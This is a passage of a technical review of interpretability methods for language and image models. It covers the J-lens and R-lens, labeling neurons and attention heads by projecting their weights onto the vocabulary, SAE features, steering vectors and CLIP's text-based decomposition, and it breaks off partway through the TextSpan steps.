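Ostrow and colleagues object that real hidden states are far from Gaussian, because a few coordinates are orders of magnitude larger than the rest. Yan and colleagues' own analysis of Qwen3-8B partly supports the objection. The mismatch between the average Jacobian and the regression slope is larger in the earlier layers, where skipping ahead does the most harm. Gurnee and colleagues also built a related lens for longer words, using average hidden states instead of derivatives. It sometimes skipped to the answer.

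The two lenses also have different targets. The tuned lens learns to predict the next token, while the J-lens also measures effects on later positions. The review gives the example "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", where the model already looks up "basketball" at the word "Jordan", although "basketball" is unlikely to come next. Attention retrieves the fact a few words later, and a derivative that extends to later positions can register this effect. According to the review, when Gurnee and colleagues restricted the J-lens to effects on the current position, it scored only mildly better than the logit lens. The review attributes the rest of the J-lens's advantage to later positions. This explanation has more direct experimental support than the one about infinitesimal changes, but it may be incomplete, because the restricted version reportedly still gave better readouts than the logit lens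 in earlier layers, a difference that the scores do not capture.

### Fitting the lens

The researcher runs the model once on each prompt and stores the hidden states. They then sum one coordinate of the target layer over all positions and run a backward pass from that sum, using the same procedure that computes derivatives during training. Each position in these models attends only to itself and earlier positions, so the result at position t contains only effects on t and later positions. Averaging over t gives one row of the prompt's matrix for every layer from a single backward pass. The researcher repeats this for each of the d coordinates of the hidden state, then averages the matrices over prompts. The prompts need no labels, and the model's weights stay fixed.

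The formula averages over later positions, but the code sums over them. *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (2026), which applies the lens to Mamba models, also defines the lens as a sum. If all prompts have the same length and every pair of positions counts equally, the two versions differ only by a constant factor, which normalization removes.

Gurnee and colleagues used 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens, sampled from text resembling pretraining data. For a model with hidden states of length 5,000, this would take 5 million backward passes. About 10 sequences, which would take 50,000 passes at that length, were enough to beat both older lenses on Claude Sonnet 4.5, and more data improved the results modestly. The reviewer's team used only four prompts to fit a lens to Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, a far larger model than most researchers study, in about an hour on eight H200 GPUs. The lens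 seemed to work reasonably well, though the team did not check it closely.

Most other choices mattered little on Sonnet 4.5. The default lens targets the second-to-last layer because including the last one sometimes added noisy tokens. Taking medians instead of means or holding attention patterns fixed gave similar readouts. Skipping the first few positions of each sequence also made no meaningful difference, but this isn't true for every model. In Qwen 3.6 27B, the first four hidden states were so large that the reviewer's team left them out.

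*Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) examines models that run the same layers several times. A lens aimed at the final state, the usual target for an ordinary transformer, did not give usable readouts on these models, so the paper uses a family of lenses, each with a target that its source state can reach.

### J-lens vectors and J-space

Each row of the matrix W · J_ℓ is the J-lens vector for one token, a direction in the residual stream at layer ℓ. Before normalization, a token's score is the dot product of its J-lens vector with the hidden state. In the toy model the vectors are (0, 2) for "spider", (0.5, 0) for "eight" and (−0.5, −2) for "the", and their dot products with (0.2, 1.0) are again 2.0, 0.1 and −2.1. A researcher can therefore check a state for one token without scoring all the others. In models whose normalization rescales each coordinate by a learned gain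 γ, the product should include the gain and becomes W · diag(γ) · J_ℓ, as Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026) write it in *U-Space*.

Ranked lists tend to contain near-duplicates, because "spider", "spiders" and "Spider" are likely to have similar vectors and score high together. Sparse decomposition gives a shorter list. An algorithm looks for a small number k of J-lens vectors whose weighted sum, with no negative weights, best approximates the hidden state. The toy state is exactly 0.5 times the "spider" vector plus 0.4 times the "eight" vector. With k = 1, the best match is 0.5 times the "spider" vector, or (0, 1.0), which accounts for 96 percent of the state's squared length.

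J-space is the set of all vectors one can build in this way from k J-lens vectors. A real model has many more tokens than coordinates, so its J-lens vectors can span the entire residual stream. If k were unlimited and negative weights were allowed, every state would then belong to J-space. A state's J-space component is the point of J-space closest to it.

Gurnee and colleagues usually set k to 25 or less. To choose this limit, they added J-lens vectors until the next one improved the match less than a random direction would. The median stopping point was about 25 vectors in the middle layers of Sonnet 4.5, but they reached it almost immediately in the first third of the model. The number of concepts may be smaller, since several vectors can correspond to the same concept.

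These vectors explained at most 10 percent of the variance in hidden states, beyond what the same number of random directions explained. *J-Space* (2026), an explainer with a small reproduction, warns against reading this figure as a share of the model's dimensions or of its information. Ostrow and colleagues prove that a direction favored by the average Jacobian can explain arbitrarily little or arbitrarily much of the variance, so a low share does not make a label wrong, though it does limit what the label covers. When Gurnee and colleagues compared J-space with SAE features, most features lay outside it, and most of those represented low-level syntax and bookkeeping. A list of 25 apt words may leave out nearly all of these features.

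### The layers where readouts make sense

On a layer-depth scale from 0 to 100, J-lens readouts in Sonnet 4.5 are coherent from about layer 38 to layer 92. Earlier readouts are mostly noise, and later ones show the next token. In one example, the researchers asked the model to silently work out 3² − 2 while copying a sentence about a painting that hung crookedly. Partway through the word "crookedly", the readout changed across layers from "arithmetic" to "nine" and then "seven", and in the last layers it showed the rest of the word.

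Several statistics change at the edges of the band. From layer 38 onward, the scores concentrate on a few tokens, and the top token tends to stay the same across neighboring positions, as a topic would. In the last few layers, this persistence drops and agreement with the predicted next token rises steeply.

All of these statistics come from the lens, so the noise in early layers could mean either that the model has no nameable concepts there or that the lens cannot find them. The J-lens vectors of the early layers occupy only a small part of the residual stream, which would make it hard to tell words apart. Gurnee and colleagues leave both possibilities open, but they ran one test that does not use the lens. They replaced a country's name in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___" with a blend of two countries' input vectors and varied the proportions. In early layers,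 the hidden state changed smoothly with the proportions. From about layer 38, it stayed close to the state for one country or the other and switched abruptly between them. The way the model represents the blend therefore changes at about that depth, but the test does not show that earlier layers lack nameable concepts.

### The three lenses compared

Gurnee and colleagues compared the lenses as readouts on their six sets of prompts with known intermediate concepts: two-step facts, questions in other languages, arithmetic with an order of operations, rhyming poetry, misspelled words, and passages that evoke an unnamed idea. They measured pass@k, the share of these concepts that appear among a lens's top k tokens at any layer. They then combined the scores for a range of k into one number, which is 1 if the lens always ranks the concept first.

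The J-lens scored highest on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was modest on two sets, two-step facts and evoked ideas, and substantial on the other four. Gurnee and colleagues also found that its directions had larger causal effects, which the score does not measure.

However, pass@k measures how often the right word turns up when the researcher already knows which word to look for, and it doesn't penalize wrong words that rank just as high. An auditor doesn't know the right word in advance and has to decide whether a prominent word is right. The reviewer finds the comparison persuasive but still expects many false positives and would like data on how common they are.

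*J-Space* repeats the spider example on the open model Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers. After the words "FACT: the animal that spins webs has", "spiders" entered the J-lens readout at layer 21, and the concept ranked first at layers 22 to 24. At layer 25 the list shifted to body parts such as "legs" and "claws". The logit lens produced "spider" and "legs" only after layer 26, and "eight" at layer 29. This is a single prompt, but it fits the pattern Gurnee and colleagues describe, in which a concept appears in the J-lens several layers before it appears in the logit lens.

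The J-lens ranks last among the lenses at predicting the next token. This is unsurprising because its average includes effects on later positions and its formula leaves out the part of the output that does not depend on the current state. It would therefore rank last on this measure even where it works as intended.

### Replications on other models

The beginner's project that measured the effect of GPT-2's bias term mainly tried to reproduce the J-lens's advantage over the logit lens, and failed. On 60 held-out prompts, its author recorded how high each lens ranked the token the model itself would predict next. The J-lens did better at 0 of 11 layers in GPT-2 small and at 1 of 23 in GPT-2 medium, by a single rank. In GPT-2 small, the J-lens's median ranks were in the thousands in the early layers, while the logit lens's stayed between 1 and 43 at every layer.

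Two checks, which anyone fitting a new lens could copy, make a coding error an unlikely explanation. With the identity matrix in place of J, the code reproduced the logit lens exactly, and its derivatives matched those from directly perturbing the network. Refitting on 150 sequences instead of 30 hardly changed the result. Skipping the first 32 positions of each sequence improved the J-lens's average early-layer rank from 8,320 to 408, but it still lost at every layer.

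The main test measured next-token prediction, and its result agrees with the original paper, in which Gurnee and colleagues report that the J-lens does worst on this task. A second test came closer to the purpose of the lens by scoring predictions up to five tokens ahead. At layer 9 of GPT-2 small, the J-lens gave the correct tokens probabilities several thousand times lower than the logit lens did, and the gap was about the same at every distance. This counts against using the J-lens to forecast upcoming text in small models. Neither test looked for an unspoken intermediate concept, so the claim that the J-lens finds such concepts more reliably remains untested on GPT-2. The logit lens also works unusually well on GPT-2, so a correction has less to fix. Running the misspelling or word-association prompts on GPT-2 would be a fairer test.

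The reviewer's team tested the original claim more directly on Qwen 3.6 27B, using a lens fitted on 25 prompts and newly written test sets. The results for other languages and misspelled words replicated. The reviewer also counts the test of evoked ideas as a success despite its low scores, because it accepted only one answer and related words ranked far above unrelated ones. On two-step facts, swapping the intermediate concept changed the model's answer, but swapping the answer's own direction always worked better, so the test could not show that the intermediate concept mattered separately. The poetry and arithmetic tests failed, which the reviewer attributes to possible mistakes by the team or to a weaker model. The coherent band was also less clean than in Sonnet 4.5 and looked more like two or three overlapping bands. The replication supports the method for some kinds of concepts, but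 how widely it works in open models remains uncertain.

Braun and colleagues provide a different kind of evidence from their work on uncertainty in reasoning models. They wrote pairs of prompts that differed in one property, such as whether the evidence conflicted, and used the J-lens to decode the difference between the hidden states. Conflicting evidence produced "controversial" and "contentious", ambiguity produced "ambiguous", and missing information produced "cannot" and "unable". The decoded words described these properties even though the prompts never named them. However, the researchers had chosen the properties in advance, which makes a fitting word easier to recognize.

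### The R-lens and other variants

Later work changes what goes into the average. Yan and colleagues measured how strongly each position affects each later one in Qwen3-8B and found that a small share of pairs accounts for most of the effect. Some of these pairs link a position to itself or its neighbors, while others involve a few positions that influence many later ones or are influenced by many earlier ones. Fitting the lens on only the top 10 to 20 percent of positions improved its recovery of intermediate concepts. Petrowitsch and colleagues describe the J++-lens, which clusters hidden states and averages the Jacobians within each cluster, so that each state is read with a matrix computed from similar contexts. Ostrow and colleagues propose a version that favors content that changes from word to word, such as syntax, but they have demonstrated it only on toy models.

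The R-lens, the variant with the most evidence behind it, targets the noisy early layers. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) defines it formally as a change to the rules of the backward pass that leaves the forward computation alone. The lens's developers reasoned that errors accumulate as derivatives pass back through many nonlinear steps, which would hurt the earliest layers most. They borrowed three rules from a technique for tracing outputs back to inputs. The first two treat normalization factors and the nonlinear part of each activation function as constants. The third gives each branch half the credit where two branches of an MLP multiply each other. Golden had frozen similar parts of the computation, along with the attention weights.

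On prompts like those of the original comparison, the R-lens found more intermediate concepts than the J-lens in every model except the smallest of each of the two types tested. The advantage grew with model size and was largest for the 284-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V4-Flash. In the sentence about Michael Jordan, "basketball" appeared at layer 4 with the R-lens and at layer 20 with the J-lens. For a question about the country where sushi originated, "Japan" appeared at layer 2 instead of layer 14. In the first half of the layers of most models, removing an intermediate concept's R-lens direction also reduced accuracy more than removing its J-lens direction, so these early readouts are probably more than loose associations. The developers have released matching pairs of lenses for eight models as *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts*.

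These results suggest that at least some of the J-lens's noise in early layers comes from the method, and that the early layers of large models do contain concepts with names. The practical gain is smaller than the layer numbers imply, because the developers' score averages over layers and so favors finding a concept early, while the J-lens usually finds the same concept in a later layer. The R-lens is mainly useful for tracing when a concept first appears, and occasionally for catching one that exists only in early layers, such as "Italy" at the word "Verona". Unlike J-lens vectors, its vectors don't measure the average effect of a small change, because the new rules replace true derivatives with a way of assigning credit. It is therefore even more important to use an intervention to confirm claims about output that are based on an R-lens readout.

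## Labeling neurons, attention heads and learned directions from their weights

The lenses read a hidden state, so a researcher has to run the model on a prompt to get one. The weights are the same for every prompt, and many of them are vectors that the model adds to the residual stream. A researcher can project these vectors onto the vocabulary without running the model. The label describes what an active component writes, but not when the component is active or how later layers respond to what it writes.

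### Neurons

A neuron in an MLP layer has two weight vectors. The first is the key, and its dot product with the incoming vector determines how strongly the neuron activates. The second is the value vector, which the neuron adds to the residual stream, scaled by the activation. Leaving out bias terms, a layer with n neurons computes

MLP(x) = f(x · k₁) v₁ + … + f(x · kₙ) vₙ

where x is the incoming vector, each k is a key, each v is a value vector and f is the activation function.

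In the toy model, the MLP could be a single neuron with key (1, 0), value vector (−0.75, 1.125) and an f that turns negative numbers into zero. For the state (0.8, 0.1) its activation is 0.8, so it adds (−0.6, 0.9), the same vector as before. Projecting the value vector gives 1.125 for "eight", −0.75 for "spider" and −0.375 for "the", so the neuron gets the label "eight". The activation scales all three scores equally, so their ranking depends only on the weights. Projecting the key gives "spider", the content that activates the neuron.

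In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space* (2022), Geva, Caciularu and colleagues applied this decomposition to a 12-layer GPT-2 and a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles. They sampled ten value vectors per layer, 280 in total, and asked graduate students in language processing to look for patterns that covered at least four of each vector's top 30 tokens. The students spent an average of 8.5 minutes on each vector.

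In the Wikipedia model, 55 percent of the top tokens belonged to a pattern, compared with 23 percent for random vectors of similar size. In GPT-2 the figures were 37 and 16 percent. These shares count tokens, so they don't measure how many neurons have a good name. Vectors averaged 1.5 patterns each in the Wikipedia model and 1.1 in GPT-2, compared with about 0.5 for random vectors. The share of tokens in a pattern varied by layer, from 40 to 70 percent in the Wikipedia model and from 20 to 65 percent in GPT-2, but every layer was at least partly readable. Earlier work led by Geva in 2021 had linked value vectors to next-token predictions only in the upper layers.

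In one fully annotated example, value vector 1090 in layer 6 of the Wikipedia model, the label "positions and directions" is reasonable but narrower than the list of tokens it describes. The top 30 tokens include "front", "ahead", "forward", "before" and "rear". The annotator assigned 24 of them to this pattern and three ("Name", "surname" and "name") to a second pattern, naming, although the rules required four. The annotator left out "hind", which also fits the first pattern, perhaps because the dictionary entry provided defined it as a spotted fish. The list also contains "Past", "prior" and "Then", so the neuron promotes words for order in time as well as in space.

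Projecting a whole MLP layer's output works less well than projecting single neurons. Only 12 percent of the top tokens in GPT-2 and 20 percent in the Wikipedia model fit a pattern, excluding patterns of punctuation and very common words. The researchers acknowledge, however, that several neurons together may express something that none of them expresses alone.

GPT-2 normalizes the stream after the neuron has written to it, and a researcher can compute the neuron's token list with or without normalizing the value vector. The two versions of the top-30 list overlapped by 64.5 percent on average, so the choice usually changes some tokens but not the topic. The sign of the activation matters more. GPT-2's activation function can return small negative numbers, and some of the largest contributions to a layer's output came from neurons with negative activations. A neuron with a negative activation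 promotes the tokens at the bottom of its list. In the gated MLPs of newer models such as Llama, activations of either sign are common, so a label should account for both ends of the list.

Geva and colleagues also used the labels to change the model's behavior. In less than five minutes, they picked ten value vectors in GPT-2 whose top tokens were words such as "thank", "safe" and "peaceful", then fixed those neurons' activations at a high value. On prompts that tend to provoke toxic text, the share of toxic continuations fell from 58.5 to 30.8 percent, while perplexity rose from 21.7 to 25.3. Ten vectors that an automatic grader had rated as non-toxic reduced the share only to 52.7 percent. Reading the top tokens therefore helped predict the neurons' effect on the output, at least for the ten as a group.

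Labeling a neuron from its value vector gives little information about what activates it. In *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space*, Dar, Geva and colleagues (2022) projected the key and value vectors of the neurons in GPT-2 medium. The top 100 tokens for the key and the value overlapped by 15 percent or more in only about 5 percent of neurons. They also fine-tuned a small GPT-2 to classify movie reviews and projected the changes in its weights. Changes to the weights that read from the residual stream often decoded to words such as "amazing", "masterpiece" and "incompetence", but changes to the weights that write to it, including the value vectors, did not. An analyst who looked only at the weights that write to the residual stream would have missed what the fine-tuning taught the model.

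### Attention heads as tables of token pairs

An attention head selects earlier positions and moves information from them. Multiplying its value matrix by its output matrix gives a single matrix, W_VO, that describes the second step. If the head attends entirely to a position with state x, it adds x · W_VO to the stream. A researcher can use the model's own input vectors in place of x and project the result:

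M = E · W_VO · U

Here each row of E is a token's input vector, and U is the unembedding matrix, transposed so that each token has a column. The entry in row s and column t measures how much the head raises the score of token t when it attends to token s. For GPT-2, this table has about 2.5 billion entries.

The query and key matrices determine where the head attends. Their product, W_QK, gives a similar table, E · W_QK · Eᵀ, whose entries measure how strongly a position containing one token attends to a position containing another. Dar and colleagues looked at both tables for hand-selected heads in GPT-2 medium, which has 384 heads. The highest-scoring pairs in these heads involved word parts, gender, geography or spelling. The heads were not a random sample, so the examples show that readable heads exist but not how common they are.

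Both tables treat the state that reaches the head as if it were one token's raw vector. Dar and colleagues justify this by rewriting any hidden state as a list of vocabulary scores, which an inverse matrix turns back into the state. The algebra is exact with a true inverse, but a person can read only the top of the list, and with a true inverse the top entries represent the whole vector poorly. They therefore use the transpose of the embedding matrix, which is not an inverse but works better in practice. They also ignore normalization and bias terms.

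The paper's best evidence that the vocabulary is a sensible set of coordinates comes from two copies of BERT that started from different random weights. Comparing their weights directly did not match up the layers in any sensible way. After the weights were projected onto the shared vocabulary, each layer tended to match the same layer in the other copy.

### Scoring heads against known relations

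*Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (2024) introduces MAPS, a systematic method based on the value-output table. Elhelo and Geva collected token pairs for 20 relations, such as country to capital, word to first letter and adjective to comparative. A head's score for a relation is the share of pairs (s, t) for which t is among the top k tokens in row s. They set k to 10 for most relations, or 25 in Llama models, whose larger vocabulary has more variants of each word. For every model but one, they first passed the token vectors through the model's first MLP, which brings them closer to what later heads receive. Scoring the lowest entries in each row instead finds heads that suppress a relation.

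A head counts as implementing a relation if its score is at least 15 percent. This threshold separates trained heads from chance fairly well. In GPT-2 xl, 250 of 1,200 heads passed it, compared with 5 of 1,200 matrices with random weights, and in the other five models no random matrix passed. But a head can qualify as "country to capital" and still miss the capital for 85 percent of the countries, so the label should be reported with its score. GPT-2 xl and both Pythia models each had at least one head that scored 97 percent or more on capitals.

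To check the scores computed from weights against actual runs, Elhelo and Geva gave the models prompts such as "This is a document about England" and projected each head's output at the last word onto the vocabulary. In Llama-3.1 8B, when the head could attend only to that word, the correlation between the scores from weights and the scores from runs was between 0.71 and 0.95 for most relations. With normal attention the correlation usually stayed high, but for the relation between a word and its last letter it fell from 0.67 to 0.36.

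Head 8.11 in GPT-2 small (layer 8, head 11) has a name-copying score of 0.88, computed from its weights, but how often it copies names depends on the prompt. It copied only 23 percent of names in the "document about" prompt, compared with 92 percent in a prompt that repeats names, such as "John -> John". The label correctly describes what the head does with a name once it attends to it, but whether it attends to the name depends on the query-key matrix, which MAPS leaves out.

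Elhelo and Geva then removed the heads with the highest scores for a relation and tested the model on questions that require it.

| Relation | Pythia 12B, intact | Relation heads removed | Random heads removed | Llama-3.1 70B, intact | Relation heads removed | Random heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.29 | 0.85 |
| Country to language | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
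| Name copying | 1.00 | 0.24 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.05 | 1.00 |
| Noun to pronoun | 0.88 | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Word to first letter | 0.91 | 0.34 | 0.87 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 |

In Pythia 12B, the heads identified from the weights clearly matter for the task. Removing the heads for capitals also left accuracy on other relations unchanged, though removing those for comparatives reduced it from 0.92 to 0.63. In Llama-3.1 70B, the effect of removing heads ranged from near-total failure on names to no change on pronouns, even with 154 heads removed. The pronoun heads may still write pronouns, but the model can do the task without them, perhaps because MLPs or other heads supply the same answer. A claim about the role of these heads would therefore be wrong even if the claim about their output is right. Because the researchers removed dozens of heads at a time, the successful tests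 are stronger evidence for the labels of the group than for the label of any one head.

The method also recovered nearly all the heads that earlier, more laborious studies of GPT-2 had identified as copying names or retrieving capitals. It found many other heads with the same operation, and it found additional relations in the heads already known. A single name often describes a head incompletely. In GPT-2 xl, 38 percent of labeled heads had relations from more than one of the four categories (knowledge, language, algorithms and translation), compared with 11 percent in Llama-3.1 70B.

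### One head from weights to label

Scoring a head against a list of relations can find only the relations on the list. Elhelo and Geva label heads without such a list by using each head's weights to pick out the relevant tokens. Head 16.11 of Pythia 6.9B is a good example.

The first step is to find the tokens on which the head acts most strongly. The researcher multiplies each token's vector by W_VO, divides the length of the result by the vector's original length, and keeps the 30 tokens with the highest ratios for the next step. Taking the highest entries in the whole table instead would favor tokens whose vectors are already long, and the entries might all come from one row. In GPT-2 xl, the pairs that the two approaches select overlap by 1 percent on average.

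For head 16.11, the selected tokens include several spellings of "week", "month" and "year". The second step is to look up the five highest-scoring tokens in each row:

- "week" gives "month", "months" and "season".
- "month" gives "year" in several spellings, and "yearly".
- "years" gives "decade", "decades", "aging", "century" and "life".
- "overnight" gives "month", "week", "weeks", "acci" and "months".

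The third step is to give all 30 rows to a language model, here GPT-4o, and ask for a short description of the pattern or the word "Unclear". GPT-4o's description was that the head connects periods of time to related, often longer ones.

The rows support this well. "Aging" and "life" suggest that the head also promotes looser associations, and "acci" is a fragment that fits neither pattern. We can claim that when this head attends to "month", it directly raises the score of "year". By layer 16, though, the state at the word "month" also contains what the previous 16 layers have added, which the table leaves out. We also don't know in which texts the head attends to such words, or whether later MLPs use or cancel its output. To claim that the model uses the head to convert units of time, we would have to test removing the head on prompts that require such a conversion.

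Elhelo and Geva ran the procedure on all 2,224 heads of GPT-2 xl and Pythia 6.9B. GPT-4o described a pattern for 62 percent of them. The share was 60 to 96 percent in the middle and upper layers and 20 to 60 percent in the early and last layers. Five graduate students checked 272 heads, and for 80 percent of these they agreed with GPT-4o about whether there was a pattern. For about 17 percent, GPT-4o described a pattern that the students could not see, so it probably invented a substantial minority of its labels. It rarely missed a pattern that the students saw, and they rated fewer than 2 percent of its descriptions as poor.

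### Singular vectors of whole matrices

Instead of choosing rows or tokens, a researcher can let the matrix itself determine which directions to label. Singular value decomposition rewrites any matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

A = s₁ u₁ v₁ᵀ + s₂ u₂ v₂ᵀ + …

Each piece has an input direction, an output direction and a strength s, and the pieces are ordered by strength. In 2022, Beren Millidge and Sid Black projected such directions for the attention heads and MLP matrices of language models onto the vocabulary and had a language model interpret the resulting lists. Elhelo and Geva object that this ignores which inputs lead to which outputs. A list such as "month, year, decade" could come from a head that maps each unit of time to the next longer one, or from a head that copies words about time. Projecting both directions of each piece helps, but it still gives two separate lists rather than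 input-output pairs.

Miyashita (2026), in *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!*, decomposed the unembedding matrix itself into directions. Each direction has a number for every token, so the researcher can read off its top tokens directly. In GPT-OSS-120B, the strongest direction favors punctuation and words such as "and" and "the", while weaker ones favor, for example, software terms ("Arguments", "Dependencies", "Errors") or numbers. In Gemma-2-2B, the strongest favors English words spelled with the long s of old books, which looks like an f. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, several consist mostly of Korean characters. Others contain words that Miyashita considered too offensive to print, and these were present both before and after the training that turned the base model into a chat assistant.

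These lists describe the vocabulary's geometry, not what the model computes. A list of offensive words means that those words lie close together in one direction. It does not show how often a hidden state points that way, or therefore how likely the model is to write them. Miyashita infers from the old spellings that Gemma's training data contained many historical documents, but rare tokens can also end up close together because training hardly moved them apart. The sign of a singular vector is also arbitrary, because reversing both directions of a piece leaves the matrix unchanged. The lowest-scoring tokens are therefore as valid a label as the highest-scoring ones, but Miyashita's code takes only the highest.

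Some interpretations claim more than the token lists support. Miyashita interprets a direction in GPT-OSS-120B whose list includes "auditor", "evangel", "imperson", "Avatar", "vamp" and "sabot" as a concept of authority and its subversion. Most of these tokens are the beginnings of longer words, which is a simpler explanation for why they appear together.

The analysis is still useful for labeling these models' components. In Gemma-2-2B, the strongest direction of the unembedding matrix is almost four times as strong as the next, so even a small amount of it in a hidden state or weight vector can raise the rank of old spellings in the readout. Tokens that rank high in the matrix's strongest directions are therefore more suspect as labels for anything else.

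### Sparse autoencoder features and steering vectors

Like a neuron, an SAE feature has two vectors. One detects the feature in a hidden state, and the autoencoder uses the other to write the feature back. Vocabulary projection uses this second vector. The top tokens are often word fragments, so researchers usually give the list to a language model and ask for a description.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared this with a second output-based method, which amplifies the feature while the model runs and lists the tokens whose probabilities rise most. The second method takes more compute, but it measures the feature's total effect, including its effect through later layers, instead of only the direct effect. The usual input-based method takes even more compute because it has to search a large body of text. Output-based descriptions were often more abstract versions of the input-based ones. This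 may help explain why combining the sources worked best, since a general theme and concrete triggers complement each other.

But a feature may respond to a word without making the model write it, as Arad and colleagues' "primary" feature does, and the projection alone does not show this.

Steering vectors have no detecting side, because researchers make them by subtracting average hidden states. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) studied how models recover from mistakes in their own reasoning. They inserted an error such as 3 + 4 = 6 into a model's reasoning on grade-school math problems. Often the reasoning ended with a wrong result, but the final answer was still right. They averaged the hidden states over these final answers, subtracted the average for normal runs, and called the difference a critique vector.

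In Qwen3-4B, its top ten tokens included "wrongly", "Nope" and "Actually", as well as the fragment "oque". Their scores ran only from 1.78 for the first token to 1.56 for the tenth, so their order means little. In the 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, the top ten included "Wait", "however" and Chinese words for "but actually".

These tokens fit contradiction at least as well as error detection, and the steering results are consistent with both. On problems with an inserted error, adding the vector raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 77 to almost 90 percent, and subtracting it lowered accuracy to just over 50. But because all of those problems contain an error, a general tendency to doubt the preceding text would also raise accuracy. A better test used a mix of correct and incorrect worked solutions. Adding the vector improved error detection by about 5 points on this test, but in a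 few settings it also led the model to reject correct solutions. Overall scores still rose with the amount of steering, which modestly favors "critique" over mere contradiction.

### Detection and naming

A component can respond to something specific and still have an unreadable projection. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (Oskin, 2026) measures how often this happens in a model designed to be readable. In the model's MLP layers, each unit combines two values between 0 and 1 into "A and B" or "A and not B". A training penalty pushes these values toward 0 or 1, so they act like switches, and a second penalty keeps them from getting stuck at one value.

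Oskin uses "detection" to mean whether a value acts as such a switch. A value counts as selective if more than half of its readings lie within 0.1 of 0 or 1 and it varies enough between inputs. "Naming" means whether the unit's output vector decodes to a recognizable category of words. In a 12-layer model with 125 million parameters, 78 percent of the MLP values were selective, but only 38.7 percent decoded with the logit lens. Allowing either the logit lens or a tuned lens raised the figure to 65.3 percent, mostly through gains in the middle layers. In the last layer, only about 10 percent decoded, and the tuned lens did not help.

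Oskin concludes that the model detects far more than it names. This is a fair summary of the two measurements, but one concerns when a unit activates and the other concerns what it outputs. A unit that switches cleanly on and off may respond to unrelated texts, so selectivity does not mean that it detects a concept. A unit whose output does not decode may still have an obvious name based on the inputs that activate it. The counts also come from a single training run, and Oskin warns that the selective share can change by tens of percentage points during training because many values lie close to the threshold.

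On the prompt "It was the best of times, it was the", the tuned lens showed "worst" in an MLP output at layer 3, about six layers before the logit lens did. Oskin takes this as a sign that the model starts computing the answer early, but it may be another case of the tuned lens predicting the answer before the model has computed it. The same problem may affect the labels of some units that only the tuned lens could name.

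Whether a unit can have its own label also depends on what it detects. At layer 10, single units detected newlines and digits just as well as all of the layer's "A and B" units combined, but the boundary between clauses was spread over 21 units and did not decode to any token. Labeling units one at a time would miss this boundary, which belongs with function vectors and other directions that have effects but no corresponding word.

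### Using J-lens vectors in place of the unembedding matrix

Nearly all of these procedures multiply a weight vector directly by the unembedding matrix, so they assume that a component's direct effect represents its whole effect. This assumption is most reasonable near the end of the model. That it is less reasonable in earlier layers probably explains part of why heads there are hard to read, though Elhelo and Geva also suggest that early layers compute general-purpose features that don't correspond to words.

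The J-lens can relax the assumption. Instead of W · v, the researcher computes W · J_ℓ · v, where v is what the component writes and J_ℓ is the average Jacobian for the layer at which it writes. With the Jacobian from the earlier toy example, the label of a neuron that writes (0, 1) changes from "eight" to "spider", because later layers turn its output into (2, 0). For a head, the table of token pairs becomes E · W_VO · J_ℓᵀ · U. The researcher has to run the model to fit J_ℓ, but only once, and can then label every neuron and head in the layer from its weights.

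The new scores include effects through later layers, but like the J-lens, they rely on averages and assume small changes. If a neuron activates only in legal documents, for example, its real effect there may differ from its score, because such documents contribute little to an average over general text. A strongly active neuron can also make a change too large for the estimate to be accurate. J_ℓ translates what a component writes, so it doesn't help label keys or query-key tables, which concern what a component reads.

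Both lists are quick to compute, and comparing them helps in judging how much to trust either. If they agree, the component's direct effect is probably a fair guide to its average effect. If they disagree, the component probably acts mainly through later layers, and the label from the raw unembedding matrix may describe only a side effect.

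## Labeling the parts of image models with text descriptions

CLIP's joint image-text space can serve the purpose of the output vocabulary that an image model lacks. It lets researchers compare parts of the image network with whole sentences as well as single words, but the labels can only come from a set of descriptions written in advance.

### CLIP's joint space

CLIP consists of an image encoder and a text encoder trained together on captioned images. Training raises the cosine similarity (the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths) between an image and its own caption, and lowers it between the image and other captions. In zero-shot classification, one encodes a sentence for each category, such as "An image of a Chihuahua", and picks the sentence closest to the image. Researchers often judge a change to CLIP by its zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet, a collection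 of photographs in 1,000 categories.

In the versions discussed here, the image encoder is a vision transformer (ViT). It cuts the image into square patches, turns each patch into a vector and passes the vectors through layers of attention and MLPs, as a language model does with tokens. An extra token, called the class token, gathers information from the patches. The model multiplies the class token's final vector by a projection matrix P to get the image's position in the joint space.

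The class token has a residual stream, so its final vector is a sum. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, use this to split the image's representation into parts:

image vector = P · (x + a₁ + m₁ + … + a_L + m_L)

The terms are the starting vector and the attention and MLP outputs at the class token. As with a language model's logits, the split is exact only if the normalization factor comes from the actual run. Each attention output is in turn a sum over heads and over the positions they attend to:

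contribution of position i through head h = α · P · W_VO · z

Here z is the normalized state at position i, α is the attention weight that the class token gives it, and W_VO is the head's value-output matrix. Summing the contributions over positions gives one vector per head, and summing them over layers and heads gives one vector per patch. All these vectors lie in the joint space, so researchers can compare them with text.

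To find which parts matter, Gandelsman and colleagues used mean-ablation, replacing a part's direct contribution with its average over ImageNet images. Doing this to every MLP at once lowered ImageNet accuracy from 75.25 to 74.12 percent in ViT-L-14, a large version of CLIP, and by at most 3.2 points in the two other versions they tested. Replacing all attention layers except the last four also made little difference, but accuracy fell drastically when they replaced those four too. They therefore labeled only the heads in the last four layers, 64 in ViT-L-14. The MLPs and earlier layers still matter indirectly, because they determine the input to the last heads.

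### TextSpan, step by step

TextSpan searches a large pool of candidate texts for the ones that explain most of the variation in a head's output across a set of images.

1. Run the model on the images and record the head's contribution to each one.
2. Encode every candidate text, and keep only the part of its vector that lies in the space of the head's outputs.
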